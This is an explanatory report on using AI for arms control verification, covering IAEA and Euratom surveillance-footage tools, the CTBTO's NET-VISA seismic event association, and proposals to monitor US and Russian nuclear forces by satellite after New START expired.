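# AI as a verification tool for nuclear, biological and chemical arms control

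## What must arms control verification show, and where could AI help?

Arms control agreements limit or ban weapons. Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping such an agreement, and monitoring means collecting that evidence with satellites, cameras, seismometers and human inspectors. Since the 1980s, researchers have suggested that artificial intelligence (AI) could do part of this work. Proposals now range from software that picks out the few interesting minutes in months of surveillance video to a system that would examine a rival's weapons secrets and report only whether the rival had cheated.

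States want verification because a state that disarms is worse off if the other side secretly does not. Schörnig (2022), of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, gives verification two fairly modest aims: to make cheating more expensive and to reveal violations while the other parties still have time to react. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, adds that verification lets a state prove openly that it is complying. It also warns that a cheating state may use the system to obtain a false finding of compliance.

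### From declaration to judgement

Verification depends on a treaty text that defines the limited items well enough for an observer to tell a permitted missile from a forbidden one. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 did not do this, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report by the US Congressional Research Service. The United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, but they never agreed what counted as a warhead, and the treaty required nothing of them before that date. Better analysis, whether by people or by AI, cannot fix such gaps in a treaty.

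Most of the stronger treaties then require declarations, in which each state reports what it holds and where. States without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium, and the United States and Russia declared their missiles and bombers under several treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that even a false declaration is useful, because the state that lies has to supply details. If Russia declared only a national total of long-range missiles, the inspecting party (the state or body that does the checking) would need to know about many of Russia's bases to disprove it. If Russia has to declare a number for every base, a visit to one of them may be enough.

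Inspectors check the declarations on site, mostly by simple means. They count items, measure them with tape measures and tip cans of nuclear material to test the weight. They also carry radiation detectors and take samples for laboratories. Between visits, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, relies on cameras and tamper-indicating seals. If a seal is intact, the last count of what is behind it is still valid.

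Remote sensing covers the places that inspectors do not visit. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other sensors, used to watch another state without that state's help. The United States and Russia have drawn most of their evidence about compliance from these systems, which they would run for intelligence even without a treaty. Treaties protect and aid this monitoring, for instance by banning interference with the other side's satellites or requiring each side to put certain missiles on display.

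Much of the evidence gathered through verification is ambiguous. A new building may be a workshop or a missile plant, and a discrepancy in the records may be a clerical error. Treaties therefore provide for consultation. New START, the last US–Russian nuclear treaty, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission for this, which Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's lead US negotiator, calls "all-important" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Some agreements also permit a challenge inspection, a visit to almost any suspicious site in the inspected state.

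In the final step, leaders judge whether an ambiguous activity breaks the treaty, whether it matters, and what to do about it. The Congressional Research Service calls this step "essentially a political, rather than technical, process." Leaders can raise the matter privately, adjust their own forces or leave the treaty. The decision can take a long time because many cases depend on how the treaty is interpreted, many rest on highly classified evidence, and some states are good at hiding things, according to the U.S. State Department's compliance report (2020).

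### Correct declarations and complete ones

Inspectors distinguish between the correctness of a state's declaration, meaning that what it declared is true, and its completeness, meaning that it declared everything it had to. A declaration that leaves out a secret factory can be correct but incomplete. Inspectors check correctness by visiting known sites and comparing them with the declaration, but to check completeness they have to search a whole country for something that may not exist.

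The IAEA's experience in Iraq showed how different these tasks are. Safeguards are the inspections, accounting and surveillance that show a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's standard arrangement with a state that has no nuclear weapons, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, concentrated on declared sites. According to Baker, this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite the inspections. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the agency more information and much wider access. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2025).

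The agency answers the two questions separately in its yearly conclusions. For 2024, the IAEA assessed 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material. The agency had not yet established that these 61 states' declarations were complete, but it was not accusing them of hiding anything.

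AI tools that check correctness are easier to test than those that check completeness. A program that reads camera footage from a declared reactor hall helps check correctness, and engineers can test it against footage from thousands of ordinary days. A program that searches satellite images for hidden plants helps check completeness, but there are few known examples to test it against. If it finds nothing, that may be only because the state hid its plant well.

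### How much detection is enough

No treaty is fully verifiable, and governments have never required one to be. In the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. Reagan administration officials thought this standard too weak. They argued that the Soviet Union might commit small violations that carried no military risk but would do political damage if they went unanswered. They asked for "effective" verification, which was meant to catch some of these small violations as well.

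The Congressional Research Service observes that the two standards were much the same in practice. Paul Nitze, defending the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, expressed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States getting some sign of it. The phrase still means roughly the timely detection of violations that matter.

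A recent case shows why verification is not expected to catch every small violation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) reports that US officials, using national technical means alone, judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the New START limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for parts of 2024, but found no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. A handful of extra warheads hardly alters the balance between arsenals of that size, whereas several hundred would.

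Imperfect detection also deters cheating, because a government that plans to cheat cannot know which of its actions the other side will notice, or how soon. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that this uncertainty grows with the number of independent sources of information about the government's actions. They add that a state that does not mind being caught cannot be deterred, which is one reason to look for preparations as well as finished weapons. An AI system should therefore be judged by whether it makes significant cheating harder to complete undetected, even if it misses some things.

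### Five regimes

The main agreements differ enormously in how much checking they allow.

| Regime | What the parties promise | Who checks, and how | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | States without nuclear weapons will not divert nuclear material to them | IAEA inspectors, with cameras, seals, samples and satellite images | In operation |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | No nuclear explosions | About 300 sensor stations that listen for blasts and sample the air; on-site inspections only once the treaty takes effect | Sensors running, treaty not in force |
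| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons | A permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons; routine visits to declared sites, challenge inspections on request | In operation |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | No biological weapons | No inspectorate; states report on themselves | In force, without verification |
| New START | Caps on US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | Each side checked the other through inspections, data exchange and satellites | Expired 5 February 2026 |

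Danger alone does not explain why some weapons treaties have stricter verification than others. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. New START got about 57 and the BWC about 19. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they rate the rules on paper, not how well they detect violations. Still, the gap is wide, even though biological weapons are dangerous too. The researchers attribute it to politics, arguing that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal power to demand strict checks of each other, while negotiations among many states tend to produce weaker ones.

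The BWC nearly got a verification protocol, but major powers blocked it in 2001. In 2025, the United States proposed an AI verification system for the treaty. The BWC's lack of verification is not unusual. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

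Baker found no known major failure by the strongest system for each type of nuclear verification: safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspection regimes of the US–Russian treaties, and the test-ban sensors. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation, and undetected cheating would not appear in the record.

New START was among the most thorough of these systems. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*, and in the first eleven months the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications about their forces. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing US support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data, and the United States did the same in return. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear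 arsenals without a legal cap for the first time since 1972.

Nothing has replaced New START. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification, but President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no arms control talks and set no timetable, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that the three powers will admit one another's inspectors soon. This explains much of the current interest in satellites and in software to analyze their data.

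### Four jobs for AI

A volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute included a section on AI in arms control analysis more than thirty years ago, when computers were still too weak to make it practical. In 2022 Schörnig surveyed small projects in translation and the analysis of images and seismic data, most still at the proof-of-concept stage, and concluded that AI should support human inspectors, not replace them. In October 2023 the International Security Advisory Board, which advises the US State Department, published a study on the subject. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the board wanted the department to work with the intelligence agencies on using AI and large data sets to detect nuclear programmes early.

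The proposals since then would have verifiers use AI for one or more of four tasks: sorting large volumes of data, spotting anomalies, combining many sources, and judging evidence too secret to show. "AI" here covers any AI system that analyses evidence of compliance, from a narrow image classifier to a general model acting as an agent.

Sorting data is the least controversial use of AI in verification. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A camera in a storage hall mostly records an empty hall. Software can set aside the hours in which nothing moves and pass the rest to a person. It can also translate and filter technical papers in Chinese, Farsi or Korean,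 languages that few arms control experts read. But software can only sort material that exists, so it can't make up for a lack of access. Iran has not let the IAEA inspect one of its enrichment plants or see the plant's design, according to an agency report described in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Spotting anomalies is harder because the system needs a baseline for what is normal. It may have to distinguish a small earthquake from a nuclear test, or a copper mill from a uranium mill. It can raise an alarm when there is no violation (a false positive) or miss a real violation (a false negative). Making the system more sensitive usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The value of an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of cases examined that are real violations. If violations are rare, most alarms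 can be false even when the detector is good.

Human analysts already combine sources when one kind of evidence is not enough. Baker cites the IAEA's investigation of a building in Syria that the agency judged very likely to have been a secret reactor. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, saying it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. After the suspect building was destroyed, the Syrians stopped the deliveries. None of these facts proves much alone. An AI system that could read customs records, procurement notices and satellite images together might notice more such contradictions, and notice them sooner. It might also mistake coincidences for patterns, so an analyst would need to see which documents it had relied on.

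Having AI judge secret evidence is the most ambitious proposal and the furthest from current practice. Much of the evidence that would settle a dispute, such as a warhead's design or a spy's identity, is too secret for any government to give to a rival. Intelligence agencies do pass tips to the IAEA, but voluntarily and unevenly, and the IAEA has to consider that a document may be fake. Engineers have long worked on a partial solution called an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no. An AI verifier would extend this from a single measurement to a whole body of evidence. In the other three jobs, a sceptical inspector can check the flagged image or shipping record directly, but here the rival would see only the verdict and would have to trust the system that produced it.

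## What does AI already do in nuclear inspections and test monitoring?

Inspectors and analysts already use AI mainly for sorting data, the simplest of the four jobs. They chiefly use it to sort surveillance footage from nuclear plants and data from the seismic network that monitors for nuclear tests. Neither use involves a machine judging whether a state has broken an agreement, but both run on real data, which makes them better evidence than any proposal.

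### Reviewing footage from nuclear plants

The IAEA and Euratom, the EU's own safeguards inspectorate, both inspect nuclear plants in the European Union. Euratom's reviewers go through thousands of hours of recordings in a video room in Luxembourg, according to *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

The reviewers check whether the operator moved nuclear material only as declared. If a crane lifts a transport cask out of a storage pool, for example, they check that the operator reported the transfer. They also have to review images that changed because someone walked past or a lamp went out.

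According to Baker, if the footage and the records disagree, the IAEA first asks the state for an explanation. It can then repeat its measurements, sometimes with a process line shut down for a recount, or request more access than the normal rules give it. Inspectors can follow up a camera alarm fairly easily because they already have a right to visit the plant.

The Commission's new tool, the Next Generation Model Trainer, lets inspectors train the software themselves. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model for each camera and each area of interest within its view. In each model, a large vision network, already trained on other images, turns a picture into a list of numbers that represents its contents. A small classifier then learns from the inspector's examples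 to sort those lists into relevant and irrelevant. Only the classifier needs training, so a modest number of examples can be enough.

Two techniques reduce the labelling further. In active learning, the software shows the inspector the pictures whose labels would improve the classifier most, typically those it classifies with the least confidence. In label propagation, it copies the inspector's label to pictures that look nearly the same. The trained model marks the periods when something relevant may have happened, and the inspector reviews them.

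Each plant needs its own model because the objects and activities that matter vary too much between plants, and no ready-made model recognises them. Developers of image recognition often pay outside workers to label large sets of pictures. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, by Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, proposed an earlier version of this workflow and pointed out that inspectors cannot outsource the labelling of confidential footage.

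Public images are also scarce. For *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States generated artificial images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, because open sources hold so few real ones. Training a model on a camera's own footage avoids the shortage, but a model trained for one hall may be no use in another, and the inspector may have to retrain it when the operator rearranges the hall.

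### What the 98% figure measures

The Joint Research Centre says its tool cuts the number of events that need manual review by 98% "while still spotting everything that matters". The 98% comes from one example, in which events over six months fell from 700 to 11. In its statement, the centre did not identify the plant or the test footage, or give the number of cameras or missed events.

Many of the 700 events seem to have been false alarms, since the centre contrasts the remaining 11 with "hours of nothing or false alarms". Shortening a list like that is easier than improving on one that an experienced reviewer has drawn up.

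A reduction in workload also doesn't show how many relevant events a tool missed, since a program that discarded every event would reduce the workload by 100%. To count misses, testers need footage that people have reviewed in full, so that they know how many relevant events it contains. Suppose they had done this and found that all 11 remaining events were relevant and that the tool had missed none. The true miss rate could still be as high as 24%, because a tool that misses 24% of relevant events has about a 5% chance of catching 11 in a row (0.76 to the power of 11). To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 relevant events without a miss.

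Ordinary footage is also limited as test material because it shows routine transfers and, presumably, no thefts. A model that reliably detects a cask leaving by the usual crane might not detect one leaving by another route. Inspectors could stage such cases. They could also watch a random sample of the footage the tool doesn't flag, to keep measuring its misses once it is in use.

The inspectorates tested the tool before Euratom began rolling it out across the EU. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues, who include Euratom and IAEA staff, ran a validation campaign at the inspectorates, and the Joint Research Centre describes a lengthy testing process with the inspectors. Their involvement makes the testing somewhat more credible, because they would have to answer for a missed diversion. A state deciding whether to rely on the tool should still ask for its miss rate on fully reviewed footage before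 asking how many hours it saves.

### Searching footage with words

FatCat, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, lets a reviewer search footage by typing a description. It uses a multimodal model, which handles both pictures and text. The model turns each picture and each phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it has been trained to produce similar embeddings for a picture and words that describe it. If the reviewer types "yellow cask on a trolley", the software can rank the pictures by how close their embeddings are to the phrase's embedding.

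Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, tested their toolkit at a training exercise, where they took images like those from real safeguards work. The software processed the images overnight, and the team presented the results on the last day. Participants who saw the results liked the text search. The test is evidence that the toolkit can process images fast enough for an exercise lasting a few days, but it does not show how many relevant images a search misses.

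A ranked search returns results even when nothing in the footage matches. If the top results are poor, the reviewer can't tell whether the object never appeared or the search phrase was a bad match for it. The tool is most useful to someone who already has a question, such as when a particular cask last left the hall. For routine review of every hour of footage, a classifier with a known miss rate seems safer.

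### What the IAEA wants from AI

In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna for a three-day workshop on AI. According to the agency's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), AI already brings gains in reviewing surveillance footage and picking out important material from open sources, but it "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions", which are the agency's formal findings about a state.

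The workshop favoured small models for well-defined tasks over broad general systems. Small models are more transparent, need less computing power and sometimes perform better. Ideas for the agency to explore included multimodal models that detect unexpected movements in footage, and software that predicts when a surveillance camera is about to fail. Participants also wanted the agency to build its own test sets for satellite images, to see how models perform on safeguards material and not just on a developer's examples.

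General models have improved a great deal since then, and the workshop's view that AI "does not reason" is now outdated. But the agency still has practical reasons for caution, because its computing resources are limited, its information security requirements are strict, and it wants people to keep control of its findings.

The IAEA has a system that continuously collects new, publicly available web pages and documents for analysts to review and tag. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, report that the agency has built prototypes that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. The researchers, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, suggest adding a language model that retrieves passages from the agency's library and bases its answers on them. Analysts could then see which passages an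 answer relies on, though the answer might still be wrong.

Document search, like any search for undeclared activities, has few known cases to learn from. Parada and colleagues note that images of weapons programmes are hard to obtain because the material is sensitive, past cases are few and a state could take many different routes to a bomb. Documents about such programmes are presumably hard to obtain for the same reasons.

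Money is a further constraint. The IAEA's regular budget covers inspections, but improvements such as new analysis tools depend heavily on extra money and help in kind from member states and other partners. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2026) lists analysis tools that include AI among 17 top-priority capabilities for which the agency needs outside support. The agency has also started an initiative, SGAi, to find uses for AI and write rules for it. Its choice of software supplier can matter politically too, as the dispute over its use of products from the US company Palantir shows.

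### An assistant for inspectors on site

Sandia's prototype, Inspecta, combines a digital assistant with a robotic one to help inspectors working inside a plant. Shoman, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections*, describe two and a half years of work on dull tasks such as examining seals, looking up information and taking notes. Evans (2024), in *AI/ML applications for Nuclear Material and Control at snl*, adds that the device can read printed characters, recognise speech and speak its replies. An inspector with hundreds of seals to check could dictate notes while the device reads each seal's number.

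The models run on the device, which helps in plants that restrict network connections. Sandia had demonstrated these functions only at laboratory scale when Shoman and colleagues published, so their results do not show how much time the assistant saves in a real inspection. Its mistakes should be easy to catch, since the inspector can reread the number on the seal in hand.

### From a tremor to a reviewed event

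Automatic processing has a much longer history in test monitoring. The CTBTO runs the test-ban network, which had 293 certified stations out of a planned 321 at the end of 2025, according to the organization's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and some collect radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to the CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna.

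The centre first processes each station's signal separately. For seismic stations, a program compares the energy of the signal over a short recent period with its average over a longer one:

R = short-term average / long-term average

When R rises above a threshold, the program records a detection with its time, its strength and an estimate of the direction the wave came from. A passing lorry can also trigger a detection.

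The next step is association, which means working out which detections belong to the same event. Waves from one earthquake reach different stations at different times, mixed with noise and with waves from other earthquakes. The software has to find a place, depth, time and magnitude that would explain a group of detections. The centre produces three automatic lists of events, about one, four and six hours after the signals arrive, each using more data than the last. These lists would give the first sign of a suspicious explosion (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023, *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*).

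Analysts then go through the third list. They correct arrival times, delete events the software assembled from unrelated detections, separate events it merged and add events it missed. For 2013 they saved 42,782 events, or about 117 a day, most of them earthquakes. Events that enough stations recorded go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which the centre shares with all states that have signed the treaty. Those states judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

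### How NET-VISA reduced missed events

From 2001 the centre relied on the Global Association program for the second step. The program divides the Earth's surface into cells, tries the combinations of detections that could have come from each cell, and then resolves the many overlaps between the resulting events. Resolving the overlaps depends on many settings, which engineers found slow and difficult to tune.

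NET-VISA, which grew out of a workshop with machine-learning researchers in 2009, treats the problem as one of probability. It searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections together, using Bayes' rule:

P(events | detections) ∝ P(detections | events) × P(events)

P(events) depends on how often events occur in each part of the world. P(detections | events) depends on how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, how much arrival times usually differ from predictions, and how often the station registers noise. A station that detects nothing also provides evidence. For example, a supposed event becomes less probable if it should have been obvious at ten stations but only two recorded it.

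The program starts by proposing events that could have caused individual detections. It then reassigns detections among these candidate events, tries 100 random changes to each candidate's place, time and magnitude, and keeps the best. Finally, it drops any candidate whose detections are better explained by noise or the lingering echoes of other events.

From July 2018 to July 2019 the centre compared both programs' automatic lists with the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

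| Program | Reviewed events found | Reviewed events missed | Entries in the automatic list that were not in the reviewed bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Association | 70% | 30% | 56% |
| NET-VISA | 86% | 14% | 53% |

NET-VISA thus missed about 55% fewer events, close to the 60% reduction reported in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017). The share of spurious events improved much less. Because NET-VISA's list was about 16% longer, an analyst checking all of it would have found slightly more entries that were not in the bulletin. Not all of these were false, because the bulletin leaves out real events that too few stations recorded.

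The reviewed bulletin is an imperfect standard for comparison because analysts built it partly from these same lists, and an event that everyone overlooked does not count as a miss. In an earlier trial, analysts returned to three days they had already reviewed and checked 116 extra events that NET-VISA proposed. They accepted 42 as real events that both the old program and the human reviewers had missed, and 6 of these were strong enough for the bulletin.

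NET-VISA uses past earthquake locations, which could be a problem because a state might test a weapon where earthquakes never happen. The designers therefore gave every place on Earth some probability of an event. When the centre ran the program on 2013 data, that year's North Korean test received a location score of −12.7 and a total event score of 821.5, so its unusual location hardly mattered. But many stations recorded that explosion clearly, and a similar penalty could matter more for a faint explosion that only a few stations picked up.

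The centre adopted the new program slowly. NET-VISA began producing a parallel list in July 2017, and from January 2018 all analysts used it as a supplement after finishing with the old list. In 2025, some 16 years after the workshop, the signatory states' technical experts approved NET-VISA as the new starting point for analysts' review, according to the CTBTO.

One of the last obstacles was that NET-VISA retrained itself every week on recent data, and experts feared that an error in one of these runs could disrupt operations. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues replaced the weekly updates with statistics from about ten years of data. In a test on eight weeks of events, the share of analysts' events that NET-VISA found rose only from 77.0% to 78.0%. This comparison included weaker events than the bulletin does, which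 helps explain why the shares are below 86%. The main benefit was consistency, and the approved version uses these long-term statistics.

The team chose to count a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one in its combined error score, because an analyst can delete a false event but may never learn of a missed one.

### What the software still misses

Analysts still search the data for events missing from the automatic list. Ali, Alamneh and Rambolamanana (2025), in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, found that this search makes the bulletins significantly more complete. About 60% of the events in the reviewed bulletin start as entries on the standard automatic list, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026).

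The weakest events matter most to a test ban because a state could try to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *Seismic noise suppression* (2026) therefore treats the detection threshold, the weakest signal the network can pick out, as critical to the whole regime.

Comparing new signals with recordings of past events can lower the detection threshold. Two explosions or earthquakes at the same place produce similar waveforms, so a match can reveal an event too weak for the ordinary detector. The study of 22 June 2020 draws on earlier work in which this method recovered a large portion of the missed events. But the method cannot cover places where no earlier event was recorded nearby.

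SIG-VISA, NET-VISA's planned successor, applies the same kind of probability model directly to the waveforms. NET-VISA receives only a list of detections, so it cannot recover information discarded in the detection step. SIG-VISA could in principle combine traces from several stations that are each too faint to trigger a detection alone. It was still a research project in 2020, when NET-VISA was already in daily use.

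Other researchers are trying to improve the first step with deep learning. PhaseNet, a widely used neural network, continuously estimates the probability that a seismic wave is arriving. Garcia, Heck and Young trained it for the test-ban network in *Deep Learning Seismic Signal Detection on the International Monitoring System* and found that it kept assigning high probabilities to false signals. In one example, a false signal scored about 0.6 and a real one about 0.5, so any threshold low enough to keep the real signal would also accept the false one.

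Many such networks are trained on earthquakes near the stations and often perform less well on distant ones, according to *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026). Steinberg (2025), of Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources, therefore retrained PhaseNet and a similar network on data from the test-ban stations. The inspectorates trained a separate model for each camera for the same reason.

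Seismic data can point to an explosion, but radioactive particles and gases show that it was nuclear. Here too, researchers are training models on past expert work, using hundreds of thousands of measured radiation spectra. Metz (2025), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argues that the models still need careful validation methods, because analysts must have high confidence in any result they report.

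### Known places, stable data and human decisions

Euratom's cameras are installed in plants that the operators have declared, and the test-ban stations are at sites listed in the treaty. The seismic network can detect an explosion almost anywhere, but the analysts know where its instruments are and how they normally behave. Software that searches a whole country for a hidden workshop has no fixed viewpoint and no long record of what is normal there.

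Keeping the data stable takes constant work. In 2025 the CTBTO carried out or completed 62 projects to replace ageing equipment at its stations, and it must then check that each renewed station meets the technical requirements. A verification system that relied on commercial satellites or trade records would depend on suppliers who can change their sensors or formats for reasons of their own.

People make the final decision in all of these systems and also supply the software's training data. NET-VISA takes its statistics from events that analysts have corrected, and the Model Trainer depends on inspectors' labels. If analysts began to accept the automatic list uncritically, their mistakes would pass into the next round of training and the usual comparisons would no longer reveal them. The data centre can guard against this by testing the analysts as well. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues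 (2025) describe one such trial in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*. In September 2024, an experienced team prepared its own bulletin, and the centre then checked three randomly chosen bulletins against it for missed and extra events.

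## Could satellites and AI replace on-site inspection of nuclear arsenals?

American and Russian inspectors have not visited each other's missile bases for several years, and Russia does not want inspections to resume. In *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025), Princeton physicist Igor Morić and Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, therefore propose that the two countries keep New START's limits and use satellites to check compliance. Their plan would probably reveal a large build-up of missiles, submarines or bombers, but it could easily miss a few dozen extra warheads. AI plays a fairly small part in the plan, which relies mostly on the inspected state to put its weapons where satellites can see them.

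### What each state would promise

National technical means require little of the inspected state beyond not interfering. Morić and Korda would add cooperative technical means, in which the inspected state helps with remote monitoring, for example by opening silo doors for a satellite.

The United States and Russia would first recommit to New START's limits, resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of their weapons, and notify each other when they build or scrap any. A joint commission would handle disputes. They could put this in a treaty or in an informal political understanding. An informal understanding would not need ratification, and China, Britain or France might find it easier to join.

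The main precedent is SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty that the US Senate never ratified. Both countries observed it until 1986 without on-site inspections, relying on satellites, intercepted signals and human sources. But SALT II dealt mainly with missile launchers and bombers, which are large. New START also capped the number of warheads mounted on missiles, and a satellite cannot see the warheads through a closed silo door.

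Commercial satellites would give governments something they lacked during the Cold War, pictures of violations that they could publish freely. A government may hesitate to publish a picture from its own spy satellites because it would reveal how much detail they can capture.

### Counting silos, submarines, mobile launchers and bombers

Missile silos are the easiest part of a nuclear arsenal to count. For each Minuteman silo, the United States dug a hole about 24 metres deep and 8 metres wide and had to move some 1,100 cubic metres of earth. According to War on the Rocks, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe cite silo-based missiles as an example of a large, fixed weapon that is comparatively easy to observe from afar.

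Satellites can photograph almost any place, but someone still has to know which pictures to examine, as China's recent build-up illustrates. Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky*, an article published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, that open-source researchers discovered 320 new Chinese silos in 2021. The article also describes an earlier find that took more luck. China had built some silos under inflatable domes, which kept off the desert weather and blocked the view from space. Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen located the site only after coming across a short film of an exercise on Chinese state media.

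Submarines are visible in port. If a country keeps them in an underground base, Morić and Korda propose that it notify the other countries before a submarine goes to sea and then display the submarine to satellites. New mobile launchers and bombers come out of a few well-known assembly buildings, so the inspecting party can watch the exits.

Mobile launchers are harder to follow once they leave the factory, because they spend their time in garages or on patrol. New START's inspectors also had trouble with them, because a base had an hour before it had to lock down after inspectors announced a visit, and Russia often used that hour to drive launchers out. Under the new plan, each launcher would carry a painted code, and crews would roll the launchers out for passing satellites, either at set times or at short notice. Crews could remove or cover the code before a patrol. The codes would also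 make cheating easier to find, because any launcher that lacked a valid code while parked at a base would be evidence of a violation.

Russia and China might still refuse to expose their mobile launchers often, because a launcher that the enemy can always find is no longer safe from attack. Morić raised this danger in Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

The clearest use for AI is monitoring nuclear bombers at air bases. Synthetic aperture radar satellites make images by sending out microwave pulses and recording the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. An algorithm would find the aircraft in each radar image, sort them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a higher-resolution optical satellite to the base to read a code painted on each bomber's wing or fuselage. Inspectors would then compare the codes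 with the declarations to check whether each bomber was at its proper base and whether any had stayed abroad longer than the agreement allowed.

Morić and Korda illustrate the first step with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. This kind of automatic recognition is also sold commercially. Khomenko, citing ABC News, reports that a Chinese company produces satellite images of US bases with the objects already tagged, and that Iran has used these images to plan strikes.

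With the painted code, the radar algorithm only has to find large aircraft, and a person can check its work against the optical picture. Without the code, software or analysts would have to tell nuclear bombers from conventional ones by small details. Nuclear-capable B-52s, for example, have a fin on each side of the fuselage that the conventional ones lack, but it is only about 30 centimetres long and would fill a single pixel in good commercial images.

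An algorithm must be much more accurate to produce an exact count than to detect a trend. Defense One (2021) reported that analysts at Stanford University had used an object-detection algorithm to count vehicles in 84 satellite images of Natanz, an Iranian nuclear site. They found a nine-fold increase over three months and inferred that construction had picked up. An algorithm that missed a third of the vehicles in every image would have shown the same increase. But if it missed a third of the bombers at an air base, a state could exceed its limit by half and still appear to comply.

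### Opening silo doors and exposing warheads

New START treated a launcher as deployed if it held a missile, and inspectors could check this on site. In Morić and Korda's remote version, the inspecting party would choose a silo or a submarine in port and name a time. The crew would open the door or hatches while a satellite passed over. Each state would accept a limited number of these inspections a year, and could cover any parts of the interior that were not relevant to the agreement.

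Whether a satellite could then tell a loaded silo from an empty one depends on its resolution, the width of ground that each pixel covers. The figures below are from a table that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency issued in 1996, reprinted by Morić and Korda.

| Object | Resolution needed to detect it | To tell one type from another | To describe its size and layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4.5 m | 1 m | 0.15 m |
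| Missile site | 3 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
| Vehicle | 1.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.06 m |
| Nuclear weapon components | 2.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.03 m |

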